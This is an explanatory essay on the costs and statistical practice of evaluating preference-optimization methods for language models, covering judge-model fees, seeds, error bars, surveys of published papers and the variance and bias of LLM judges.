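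The remedy is to judge the old method again alongside the new one. This requires the older paper's saved answers or its released checkpoint. If neither exists, the team has to retrain the baseline. Each time a judge model is retired, the next paper's costs therefore go up.

Arena-Hard compares every answer with one from GPT-4's first version, which OpenAI shut down in March 2026. Saved reference answers still work for the 500 existing prompts, but nobody can buy reference answers to new prompts. A team that wants a larger test therefore has to choose a new reference model, and its win rates won't be comparable with the published ones.

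The undated documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, still lists the retired GPT-4 Turbo version as the default AlpacaEval judge. Users now have to choose a substitute, so two papers that both report "AlpacaEval" may have used different judges.

### A bill for 240 checkpoints

Li's careful comparison of post-training methods involved training about 240 small checkpoints, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in roughly 235 hours on H100 processors. At $3 an hour, this came to about $705, or just under $3 per run. Judge fees would have added to that total, but the study had none because it used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers.

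The next table shows what judging would have cost if the models had instead been trained for conversation and each checkpoint had been evaluated on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. It gives the cost of one complete pass per checkpoint and of three.

| Judge | AlpacaEval, one pass | AlpacaEval, three passes | Arena-Hard, one pass | Arena-Hard, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at release prices | $2,400 | $7,200 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
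| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,920 | $5,760 | $4,800–8,000 | $14,400–24,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $480 | $1,440 | $1,200–2,000 | $3,600–6,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $24 | $72 | $60–100 | $180–300 |

At release prices, one Arena-Hard pass per checkpoint would have cost more than eight times as much as all the training, and three passes about 25 times as much. With Sol as the judge, one AlpacaEval pass costs somewhat less than the training. With Luna, judging is a minor expense.

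The figures for three passes are upper limits, because a single call can request several verdicts, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) did. The provider then charges once for the text the judge reads and again only for the text it writes for each verdict. On AlpacaEval, where the judge writes one token, three verdicts would cost barely more than one. The saving is smaller on Arena-Hard because the judge writes a solution each time. Repeated verdicts may also be a poor use of money there, since LMSYS's three passes differed so little.

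Whether judging or training costs more depends mainly on the length of the training run. At $3 per processor-hour and the benchmarks' release prices, training costs more than one AlpacaEval pass after about 3.3 processor-hours and more than one Arena-Hard pass after about 8.3. Li's runs averaged about one hour. A run that occupies eight processors for four hours costs $96, so a $25 Arena-Hard pass is about a fifth of the cost of another seed. For Li's models, it would be almost nine tenths. The main expense discouraging extra seeds is therefore judging in studies of small models and training in studies of large ones.

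Online reinforcement learning also makes training a larger share of the total cost, because the model has to generate new answers throughout the run. In Li's study, an online method at half a billion parameters cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and used two processors instead of one. If a paid judge scores the answers during training, its fees add to the training cost.

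Hardware limits left gaps even in this inexpensive study. Li reports no online results for the 3B and 7B models because each such run needs two processors. Full fine-tuning of the 7B models did not fit on the available hardware, so Li trained only a small set of added parameters. Both gaps affect comparisons across model sizes, which matter because the ranking of methods changed with size.

### Agent evaluations

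Costs rise steeply when the model under test is an agent that works through a task in many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, compiles examples of these costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, testing each combination once. Running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000.

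The case for repeated runs is strong here. The article cites a test of customer-service agents in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed all eight times. Evaluators can't see this drop from a single run, and the drop matters for safety because even one failure in eight may be unacceptable.

Grading an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and a judge model checks the results against 8,316 criteria. Running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper. Grading adds $66 per paper with the smaller o3-mini as judge, or about $830 with o1. For all 20 papers, the o1 judge would cost around $16,600, about twice as much as the agent. OpenAI has since retired both models.

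These evaluations measure agents' capabilities, so they have little bearing on a DPO variant tested on single answers to chat prompts. They become relevant when alignment researchers test agents, for example on whether a model refuses harmful tasks while using tools. According to the article, a laboratory able to fine-tune a 7B model can't assume that it can afford the benchmarks "the field takes seriously". That is true of PaperBench, where one evaluation costs about $9,500, but not of AlpacaEval. For companies that spend $50 million to $100 million on training a leading model, even the agent evaluations are a negligible expense.

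### How far prices explain small studies

The cost of judging is a weak reason for using too few prompts in a paper's main comparison. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4,700 prompts. Judging both DPO and the invented team's variant on them would cost about $117 at AlpacaEval's original price of at most 1.24 cents per judgment, or about $23 with GPT-6.2 Sol.

The additional prompts need not be expensive either. Li and colleagues estimate that filtering 200,000 user queries for Arena-Hard cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo and would cost about $45 with a model whose weights anyone can download. They applied the same procedure to 150,000 conversations from another source and found more than 4,500 high-quality prompts. Questions written by experts can cost far more. GPQA, a science test with 500 questions, cost over $120,000 to create.

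Evaluation costs more when the team wants the same precision throughout the paper. Judging 50 checkpoints (ten recipes with five seeds each) on 4,700 prompts would cost about $2,900 at AlpacaEval's release price and about $11,750 at Arena-Hard's, plus $4,800 for training if each run costs $96. The team could use a smaller version, because averaging over five checkpoints also reduces answer noise, but even that costs far more than one seed per row on a standard test. Money is therefore a more plausible reason for thin ablation tables and missing seeds than for a small test set in the main comparison.

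Research groups report tight budgets. LMSYS judged each model on its first Arena-Hard leaderboard only once "due to limited budget", although Microsoft had donated OpenAI credits. Dubois and colleagues also thank OpenAI and Together AI for credits. But a second pass over the leaderboard's 35 models would have cost only about $875 at LMSYS's own price.

Judging has also become much cheaper for teams that don't insist on the strongest judge. The first version of GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. Prices for small models have fallen faster. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30, 2026. Prices for the strongest models have changed little; GPT-6.2 Astra costs about as much as GPT-4 Turbo did.

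A team can avoid the provider's fees by running an open-weight judge on its own processors, but it still pays for processor time. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for comparing judges, puts the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B at $4.16 per 1,000 judgments. AlpacaEval's documentation lists the older Llama 3 70B at $0.40, compared with $13.60 for its original GPT-4 judge. Those two judges agreed with the majority of human raters almost equally often, Llama 3 70B 67.5% of the time and GPT-4 69.2%.

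The cheap judge had a larger bias, however. When one answer was clearly longer, Llama 3 preferred it 79% of the time and GPT-4 68%. Spending the savings on more prompts would not reduce this bias. Newer small models also have low prices, but a team can't infer their biases from price and would first have to check them against human ratings or a stronger judge.

Time can be a tighter constraint than money before a conference deadline. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the provider's limit on requests per second stretched the work to about 18 hours per judge. That covered ten repetitions for up to 30 combinations of model and test, so a single repetition for a typical paper would take a few hours at most. Retraining with more seeds can take much longer if a team has only a few processors.

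Li's $705 study suggests that habit plays a part as well as cost. When the models are small and an answer key replaces the judge, a modest research budget covers five seeds per method, so cost does not explain a single-seed comparison under those conditions. Leaving out confidence intervals saves no money, since AlpacaEval's software already reports the standard error.

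## Surveys of papers: which uncertainty is reported and which ablations are run

If judge fees were the main reason papers lack error bars, papers with free scoring should usually have them. Surveys of published work allow a rough check, because most of these surveys cover research in which software scores the answers. Individual alignment papers show in more detail what authors repeat, what they test only once, and what reasons they give.

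### Benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed papers that did not fit, such as opinion pieces, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522. For each of the 445 they kept, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark measured, how it scored answers and how the authors supported their claims.

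Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers did not always agree. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

Judge fees can't explain most of the missing statistics. Only 17.1% of the papers used an LLM judge, even for part of the scoring, and only 13.0% used human ratings. At least about 54% of the papers used neither and reported no uncertainty, even if those two groups did not overlap with each other or with the 16.0% that did report it. For most of these papers, a standard error would have taken only a short calculation on existing results.

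The 16% figure can't serve as an estimate for alignment method papers, which usually compare more similar models and so need error bars more. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks measured alignment, and the review excluded tests that companies released without publishing at a conference.

### Older surveys of language research

Card and colleagues found evidence of low power before LLM judges came into use. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with answer keys. Most of these papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used how often similar models agree to estimate what a test would have found. Only about 46% of the improvements had adequate predicted power, and about 51% would have been significant. The problem was worst on the three smallest test sets, which had 147 to 1,821 examples. The average claimed gain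 on these sets was below the smallest detectable gain, while on the larger sets it was above.

Card and colleagues also examined 117 comparisons that used paid human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had 100 items with three ratings each. With typical variation between raters and items, this design could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Cost may have kept these samples small. But about half of the GLUE improvements were also underpowered, even though scoring was free there and the size of the test set was the limit.

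In machine translation, it is even clearer that cost does not explain the problem. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. A growing number drew conclusions only from differences in BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one, without a significance test or human evaluation. Both BLEU and a significance test cost almost nothing to compute. Recent papers also tended to copy scores from earlier work without checking that the data and scoring were comparable. Copying does save money, because it avoids having to retrain, or at least rerun, the older system.

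### Four recent preference-optimization papers

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how preference optimization researchers handle these choices. They are illustrative examples, not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common a practice is.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data before training, by removing doubtful pairs or flipping their labels. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) develops a theory of how DPO and related methods behave during training and uses it to design a new variant, TPO-S. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes GraphDPO, which learns from a ranking of several answers instead of separate pairs. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses preference optimization to stop reasoning models from abandoning promising lines of thought.

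| Paper | Scoring | Repeats behind the main scores | What the reported spread covers | Where the evidence is thinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li | GPT-4o judge on 200 prompts per dataset, plus a reward model | None reported | No error bars; two further reward models as a check | Only the top 2 of 13 methods tested with other training algorithms and base models |
| Xu and colleagues | Automatic, no judge | Five training seeds | Variation between seeds | One setting varied on one model with one seed |
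| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Answer keys and program tests, no judge | "Multiple seeds" | Variation between seeds | Ablation table on one benchmark, without error bars |
| Peng and colleagues | Answer keys and program tests, no judge | Eight test runs on AIME 2024, two on LiveCode | Averages over test runs | One test run each on MATH-500 and GSM8K |

Only Yeh and Li use a paid judge. Their datasets cover helpfulness and harmlessness, so their results concern alignment directly. Xu and colleagues test instruction following with IFEval, which needs no judge, but much of their other evidence comes from mathematics. The remaining two papers use mathematics and programming for both training and testing. They show how researchers evaluate preference optimization when scoring is cheap, and these practices may not carry over to tests that need a judge.

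### How much a smaller judged test saved

Yeh and Li judged only 200 randomly selected prompts per dataset, citing cost, although three of their four test sets have between 6,092 and 8,552 prompts. The judge compares a model trained on cleaned data with one trained on the original data, and the main result is the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data wins or ties. At a win-or-tie rate of 65%, which is typical of their results, 200 prompts give a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

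By the paper's own figures, judging 200 prompts instead of the complete test sets saved little money. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o as a cleaning method, and checking about 160,000 training pairs cost roughly $350, or 0.2 cents per judgment. At that rate, judging one model on 200 prompts in both orders costs less than $1. The main text reports 164 different comparisons, which would cost about $140 in total. With the complete test sets, they would have cost about $4,100, of which the main comparison of the 13 methods would have accounted for $1,300.

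Training probably cost much more than judge fees. Each model needed up to three and a half hours on four H200 processors, which would cost up to $42 at the $3 per processor-hour price in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. A second seed for every model in the main comparison would have cost up to about $2,400. Yeh and Li may have had other reasons to limit the number of judge calls, such as time or a fixed budget for paid services.

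A reward model supplied a second score, and it often disagreed with the judge. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, the judge gave all 13 cleaning methods a win-or-tie rate of at least 58%, but the reward model scored 10 of the 13 below the model trained on uncleaned data. One likely reason is that ties count in favour of the model trained on cleaned data, so two equally good models would score above 50%. If the judge declared a tie on 20% of prompts, for example, equal models would score 60%. Using more prompts would make the rate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would have solved the problem without any further evaluation.

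For the five of 13 methods that require choosing how much data to remove or flip, Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. If all four settings were equally good, picking the best on 200 prompts would add about 2.5 points to the win-or-tie rate, assuming Wang's rule for the noise between two models applies. The best cleaning method overall, a majority vote among six reward models, did not require this choice, so the inflation would understate its lead over those five.

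### What an interval over prompts leaves out

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is an older example of good reporting on the standard judged tests. It introduced a popular DPO variant that does not compare the model with its starting point. The paper observed that MT-Bench separated the competing methods poorly, and suggested that small differences on it could be due to chance because the test is small. Its appendix gives standard deviations and 95% confidence intervals for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Like the intervals of Qu and colleagues, these describe particular checkpoints rather than the training recipe.

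Such an interval can mislead readers who apply it to the recipe. Suppose two recipes are equally good, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points over prompts, and checkpoints from each recipe vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Seed noise then contributes its own standard error of 1.4 points to the difference between two checkpoints, and the two errors combine in quadrature to give a total of 2 points. A nominal 95% interval based only on the prompt error contains the true difference of zero just 83% of the time, so 17% of such comparisons produce a false finding.

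More prompts make this worse. With 16 times as many, the standard error over prompts falls to 0.35 points, but the seed noise remains. The interval then excludes zero in 64% of comparisons between equally good recipes, and these differences come out significant. They are differences between two checkpoints, and it is a mistake to attribute them to the recipes.

### What an interval over seeds leaves out

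Xu and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main table. They trained three models with eight methods, using five seeds each, and tested the trained models on IFEval. Their TPO-S had the highest average on all three models. It beat SimPO by 2.6 points on one model (p = 0.013), 0.5 on another (p = 0.047) and 0.3 on the third (p = 0.36). Only the 2.6-point gain remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. They draw the suitably modest conclusion that TPO-S is competitive rather than a new best method.

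Their error bars omit variation across prompts, while SimPO's omit variation across seeds. All the checkpoints answered the same IFEval prompts, so the five seeds show how much the recipe's results vary on those prompts, not how the ranking would change on others. Covering both sources of variation requires the prompt-level results for every seed, which the evaluation had already produced.

The number of seeds also matters. Liu, Sun and colleagues do not state it, but it can be inferred from their MATH-500 results. The test has 500 questions, so each run's score is a multiple of 0.2 points. The LiPO baseline averages 85.40 with a standard deviation of 0.28, which fits two runs that scored 85.2 and 85.6. The figures for all seven baselines with error bars fit two runs, while those for both versions of GraphDPO fit three.

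A standard deviation estimated from two or three runs is very unreliable. On GSM8K, GraphDPO leads the best baseline by 1.46 points, which Liu, Sun and colleagues describe as roughly 14 times the pooled standard deviation. They pooled only those two methods, which happen to have the smallest standard deviations on this benchmark, 0.09 and 0.11 points. Pooling all nine methods gives a standard deviation of a little under 0.5 points, about a third of the lead. The lead is still decent evidence that GraphDPO does better on these questions. It could also change with different questions. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.75 points for a single pair of runs at this accuracy, though averaging over seeds would reduce it.

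Peng and colleagues instead repeated the test, with more runs for smaller tests. They ran AIME 2024 (30 problems) eight times, LiveCode (400 problems) twice, and two tests of similar or larger size once. They justify the single runs by the size of the tests and the stability of the models' answers, and do not mention cost. This is a reasonable way to allocate limited runs, but repeating a test reduces only the noise from variation in a model's answers. If that variation and the choice of problems contributed equally to the variance, eight runs would lower the standard error of a 50% score on AIME from 9.1 to 6.8 points. The remaining error comes from having only 30 problems.

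### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers that don't include a checklist. One item on it is whether the paper reports error bars or "other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reproduces the instructions, which give "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive" as an example of a proper justification for answering no. This wording does not distinguish error bars that require extra seeds, which can take a lot of compute, from a standard error over prompts, which requires no extra runs.

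Three papers show how authors answer the question in practice. All three answered yes, and none needed the excuse.

Xu and colleagues cited their five seeds and p-values, which answers the question. Yeh and Li wrote that they "report the average rewards calculated by different reward models". This is a useful check of whether the result depends on the choice of reward model, but it doesn't measure variation between prompts or seeds. Liu, Liu and Cohan, who compare how well models generate answers with how well they judge them, cited a stability analysis in which they removed one model at a time and recalculated the correlation between the two rankings. This tests whether the result depends on any single model, but not whether it depends on the choice of prompts.

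A survey that only counted yes answers would therefore overestimate how many papers have error bars. A better survey would record which source of variation each error bar covers. The checklist already tells authors to state this, giving the train/test split and initialization as examples.

Liu, Liu and Cohan say elsewhere that evaluating one model took about 80 million tokens, which made the full study prohibitively expensive for some proprietary models. At GPT-4 Turbo's old price of $10 per million input tokens, that would be about $800 per model. Cost limited which models they included, rather than whether they reported uncertainty.

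### Which ablations authors run

Authors can answer yes to the checklist question if they report error bars "at least for the experiments that support the main claims of the paper", even if an ablation table has none, as in the papers by Xu and colleagues and by Liu, Sun and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues tested how much label smoothing, which softens the preference labels, affects TPO-S by trying five values on one model with one seed. Accuracy in telling preferred from rejected answers ranged from 49% to 52%, and they concluded that the exact value hardly matters. Their five-seed results for TPO-S on the same model and dataset have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. They could easily have missed a real difference of that size between two smoothing values.

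Neither scoring nor training looks expensive enough to explain the single seed. The accuracy measure needs no judge, and the paper's full-scale runs took about 90 minutes for 3,000 training steps on one processor. The label-smoothing runs had 5,000 steps, so four more seeds for all five values would have taken roughly 50 processor-hours at that pace, or $150 at $3 an hour. But this would have increased the paper's total computing time of 153 hours by about a third.

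Another experiment in the same paper shows how a single seed can mislead researchers about which setting is best. Xu and colleagues varied how strongly DPO pushes down the rejected answer and measured accuracy on 50 difficult mathematics examples. With one run per value, a strength of 0.6 scored highest at 100%, and ordinary DPO, which has a strength of 1, scored 98%. Averaged over two or three seeds, those scores fell to 91% and 89%, and a strength of 0.5 scored highest at 97%.

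In their ablation of GraphDPO, Liu, Sun and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt and whether training included a verified solution. They ran the eight combinations only on GSM8K and reported one number for each. With eight answers per prompt, the verified solution added 0.33 points, which they call comparable to seed-level noise. They also used the GSM8K results to set the number of answers for the other two benchmarks. Judge fees were not a constraint, since all three benchmarks score answers automatically. Training is a more plausible constraint because GraphDPO is an online method.

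Yeh and Li tested only the best two cleaning methods with seven other training algorithms and four other base models, on all four datasets. Including the other 11 methods would have meant training 484 more models, at a cost of up to about $20,000. Judging them on 200 prompts each would have added only about $420. They chose the two methods from results with one trained model per entry, so a method that scored poorly because of an unlucky run was not tested again. The study also doesn't show whether a method that did poorly with DPO would have done well with another algorithm.

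Some ablations need no extra runs. Four of the methods in Xu and colleagues' main table differ only, or almost only, in whether they use a reference model and label smoothing, and they cover all four combinations. Xu and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of each choice from results on three models with five seeds each. Removing the reference model added 1.2 points on average, and adding label smoothing to a method without a reference model added 1.1. This works only when the relevant variants are already among the baselines, but the ablation then has as many repeats as the main result.

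### Does cost explain the pattern?

Some authors say that cost limited their evaluations. Yeh and Li cite it as a limit on judged prompts, Liu, Liu and Cohan on their choice of models, and the developers of OSWorld-Pro and Arena-Hard on repeated passes of a judge. These statements show that researchers consider evaluation costs and sometimes cut their tests because of them, but not that the savings were large. None of the statements explains why a standard error is missing.

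The choice of ablations is also at least partly consistent with a cost limit. Authors put most of their repeats into the main table and test side questions on fewer models, datasets or seeds, as expected if each new training run were expensive. This pattern fits a limit on training better than a limit on judging, because it also appears in papers that use no judge. But some of the missing runs, such as the extra seeds for label smoothing, would have cost little.

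These papers don't show whether cost caused the pattern. Ablation tables would be just as thin if authors had plenty of money but saw no reason to spend it on more ablations. Amazon researchers wrote both the GraphDPO and the TPO-S papers, and Amazon could afford a few more runs, although a particular team there may have a small allocation. A survey that tracked the number of prompts and seeds per paper as judge prices fell would provide better evidence. If cost was the constraint, both numbers should have risen, especially in papers that use a judge.

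Page limits are another possible but weak explanation for missing ablations and standard errors. Xu and colleagues saved space by moving several experiments to an appendix, which makes the results harder to find but doesn't require leaving any experiment out. A standard error adds only a few characters to a table cell.

Reviewers' expectations probably matter more. If a conference requires error bars only for the main claims and accepts a loosely related analysis in their place, authors gain little by doing more. Authors may also prefer a clean table, since an error bar larger than the gain invites criticism. The surveys are consistent with both explanations but don't test either directly. Xu and colleagues do show, however, that some authors will publish a p-value of 0.36 for their own method.

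Arawjo (2026) offers a different explanation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*: many researchers do not know which statistics are appropriate, and their tools do not help them. Most existing advice assumes large test sets, and at the time of writing two widely used evaluation tools, Weave and promptfoo, did not quantify uncertainty. Arawjo's own earlier tool drew bar charts without error bars. This would explain why statistics are missing even where scoring is free, as in most of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed. The explanation is less convincing for AlpacaEval, because its software supplies the standard error.

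## Experiments on judges: random error, bias and false findings

A team can reduce a judge's random error at a known price by averaging repeated judgments, but this leaves the judge's bias unchanged. Bias needs a different remedy, and it can make two equally good methods look significantly different.

### Another judgment or another prompt

Suppose a team collects one answer to each of n prompts and has a judge score every answer k times. Let E be the variance between repeated judgments of one answer. Let A be the variance that would remain between answers if the team averaged unlimited judgments of each, which contains prompt noise and answer noise. Then

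variance of the mean score = A/n + E/(n × k)

More judgments per answer reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. Near a 50% win rate, a single verdict has a variance of 0.25. If 0.20 of that is A and 0.05 is E, 500 prompts with one judgment each give a standard error of 2.2 points. Judging every answer a second time lowers it to 2.1 points, and no number of repeat judgments can lower it below 2.0. Adding 500 new prompts with one judgment each instead lowers it to 1.6.

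New prompts also cost something to find and answer. Let P be that cost per prompt and c the price of a judgment. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to (A + E/k) × (P + k × c). Comparing this product for k = 1 and k = 2 shows that a second judgment is the better purchase only if

P/c > 2A/E

In the example, a prompt and its answer would have to cost more than eight judgments to justify judging the same prompt a second time. That can happen with questions written by experts or with long agent runs, but seldom with chat prompts from existing logs. A second judgment also makes sense once the team has used every prompt in a test set it can't extend.

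Adding questions also worked better than repeating them in an experiment without a judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance. At every budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding more questions first. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split for a test with a limited number of items, but a team has to estimate the relevant variances first. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving extra judgments only to the answers whose scores vary most.

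Measuring E requires the judge to score the same answer afresh each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had judges score each answer three times, but found that the service relaying the calls had returned a stored copy of the first reply in 99.8% of cases. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

### Rotating judges over prompts

Zhu and colleagues extend the formula to a team that draws K judges at random from a panel of T. Each judge has an offset, which is how far its average score for a model lies above or below the panel's average. With m answers per prompt,

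variance of the mean score = prompt variance/n + answer variance/(n × m) + residual variance/(n × m × K) + (offset variance/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The last term doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so the team can reduce it only by adding judges. It falls to zero when the team uses the whole panel.

To measure these terms on MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues generated ten answers to each of the 80 questions with five models and had all five score every answer from 1 to 10. For Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt, answer and residual variances were 0.88, 0.24 and 1.13, and the offset variance was 0.50. With one answer per question and one judge, averaging over the 80 questions reduces the combined contribution of the first three terms to 0.028, so the choice of judge accounts for about 95% of the score's variance. Using 800 questions instead of 80 would lower the standard deviation of the score from 0.73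 to 0.71 points.

Having all five judges score every answer removes the offsets but costs five times as much. Zhu and colleagues' method, CyclicJudge, shuffles the questions and assigns the judges in turn, so that each judge scores 16 of the 80 questions. Because the offsets sum to zero by definition and every judge scores the same number of questions, the offsets cancel in the average, and the team still pays for only 80 judgments. Picking a judge at random for each question spreads the questions unevenly across the judges, so some of the offset variance remains.

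In a test with five judgments per question, CyclicJudge had 27% to 40% less variance than random assignment. Zhu and colleagues also drew 5,000 subsamples and checked how well each design recovered the full panel's ranking of the five models.

| Design, five judgments per question | Rank correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.72 | 51% |
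| Random judge for each answer | 0.96 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.97 | 27% |
| CyclicJudge | 0.98 | 20% |

Most of the improvement in rank correlation comes simply from using several judges. The comparison also somewhat favors panels, because it treats the panel's own average as the truth. If all five judges are biased toward long answers, rotation preserves that bias in full. CyclicJudge costs the same as a single judge only if the judges have similar prices.

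The 95% figure overstates the danger for a typical alignment paper, which compares two methods under the same judge. A judge's bias distorts that comparison only when it favors one method over the other, not when the judge is equally harsh to both. Gemini 3 Flash's average score on MT-Bench ranged from 8.0 to 9.9 depending on the judge, but its lead over GPT-5.2 was between 0.11 and 0.19 points under four of the five judges. The fifth judge, GPT-5.2 itself, scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's.

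### Bias that favors one model

Anand measured it separately, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges rated answers from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set that Anand selected for telling systems apart. With one judge and unlimited questions, a difference between two systems has to exceed

1.96 × √(2 × variance of judges' disagreement about particular systems)

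before it is larger than a change of judge would typically produce. This threshold was between 0.40 and 1.09 points. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points, and all 17 of those on MT-Bench were below the threshold for MT-Bench's actual size.

Those 17 gains could still be real. The threshold is a test of whether a result would hold under another judge, which is harder to pass than a test on new prompts. It also comes from systems that differ much more than two checkpoints trained from the same model, and judges probably disagree less about similar answers. One of the nine judges was deliberately weak, and two others were judges nobody would normally choose. Leaving out those three raised the highest reliability a single judge could reach on MT-Bench from 0.60 to 0.80. Reliability here is the share of variance in the scores that reflects real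 differences between systems.

Win rates largely avoid the problem. When judges compared two answers directly, in both orders, the best possible reliability with one judge rose to 0.986, although Anand tested this on only 11 systems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use direct comparison, so a single judge may be adequate for them. A system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first, but showing both orders balances out this bias. Even so, 70% of 53 published win-rate gains were smaller than the threshold for the size of their test. Those gains come from judged benchmarks in general, though alignment papers are among the main users of such benchmarks.

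Reliability also depends on the judge's instructions. Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3, with no extra cost per call.

### Cheap fixes on RewardBench 2

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham compared several inexpensive ways to improve LLM judges. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests judges on queries with known correct answers. Each example has a query and four responses, and the judge rates each response separately from 1 to 10. The judge succeeds only if it scores the correct response above the other three, so a tie for the top score counts as a failure.

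The two most effective changes were averaging eight scores per response and adding a sentence to the judge's instructions about what matters for the type of task, such as whether a response appropriately refuses a harmful request. Costs in the table are relative to one GPT-5.4 score per response.

| Judge | Scores averaged | Added criterion | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7% | 1.0× |
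| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | no | 72.3% | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | yes | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | no | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5% | 1.2× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | no | 84.8% | 1.3× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | yes | 85.8% | 1.3× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | no | 71.4% | 0.4× |

The best result was 85.8%, 13.5 points above the baseline. The baseline used a single score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gain includes the effect of changing models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the two changes together added 11.9 points. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the benefit of averaging eight.

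The remaining ideas were not worth their cost. Combining averaging with a scored example in the judge's prompt gave 81.7% at 5.6 times the baseline cost, and adding the criterion gave 82.6% at 6.8 times. Blending the scores of a small and a large judge gave 80.2% at 6.1 times. Calling the large judge more often when the small judge's scores were inconsistent gave 74.9% at 1.6 times.

Much of the benefit of averaging probably comes from breaking ties. With one score per response, 20.4% of GPT-5.4's examples ended in a tie, but averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5%. If these were all ties for first place, averaging also raised the share of examples in which a wrong response won outright from 7.9% to 14.0%. An alignment paper that counts a tie as half a win would gain much less from averaging than the table suggests.

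The added criterion costs almost nothing and helps with safety, where it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6% with a single score. Averaging scores makes individual verdicts more accurate, but an alignment paper needs an accurate average over a whole test set, and spending the money on new prompts usually improves that more. Higher accuracy also doesn't show whether the remaining errors favor one training method.

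### Why a small bias becomes significant

Suppose two methods are equally good, but one produces longer answers and the judge's preference for length raises that method's win rate by 2 points. Near a 50% win rate, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 2.2 points for 500 prompts, and about 15% of studies would produce a false significant result. With 4,900 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the false result appears in 80% of studies. A test of that size also has 80% power to detect a real 2-point gain, because a gain and a bias of the same size have the same effect on the win rate. The ratio of bias to standard error grows with the square root of the number of prompts, so any constant bias will become significant in a large enough test.

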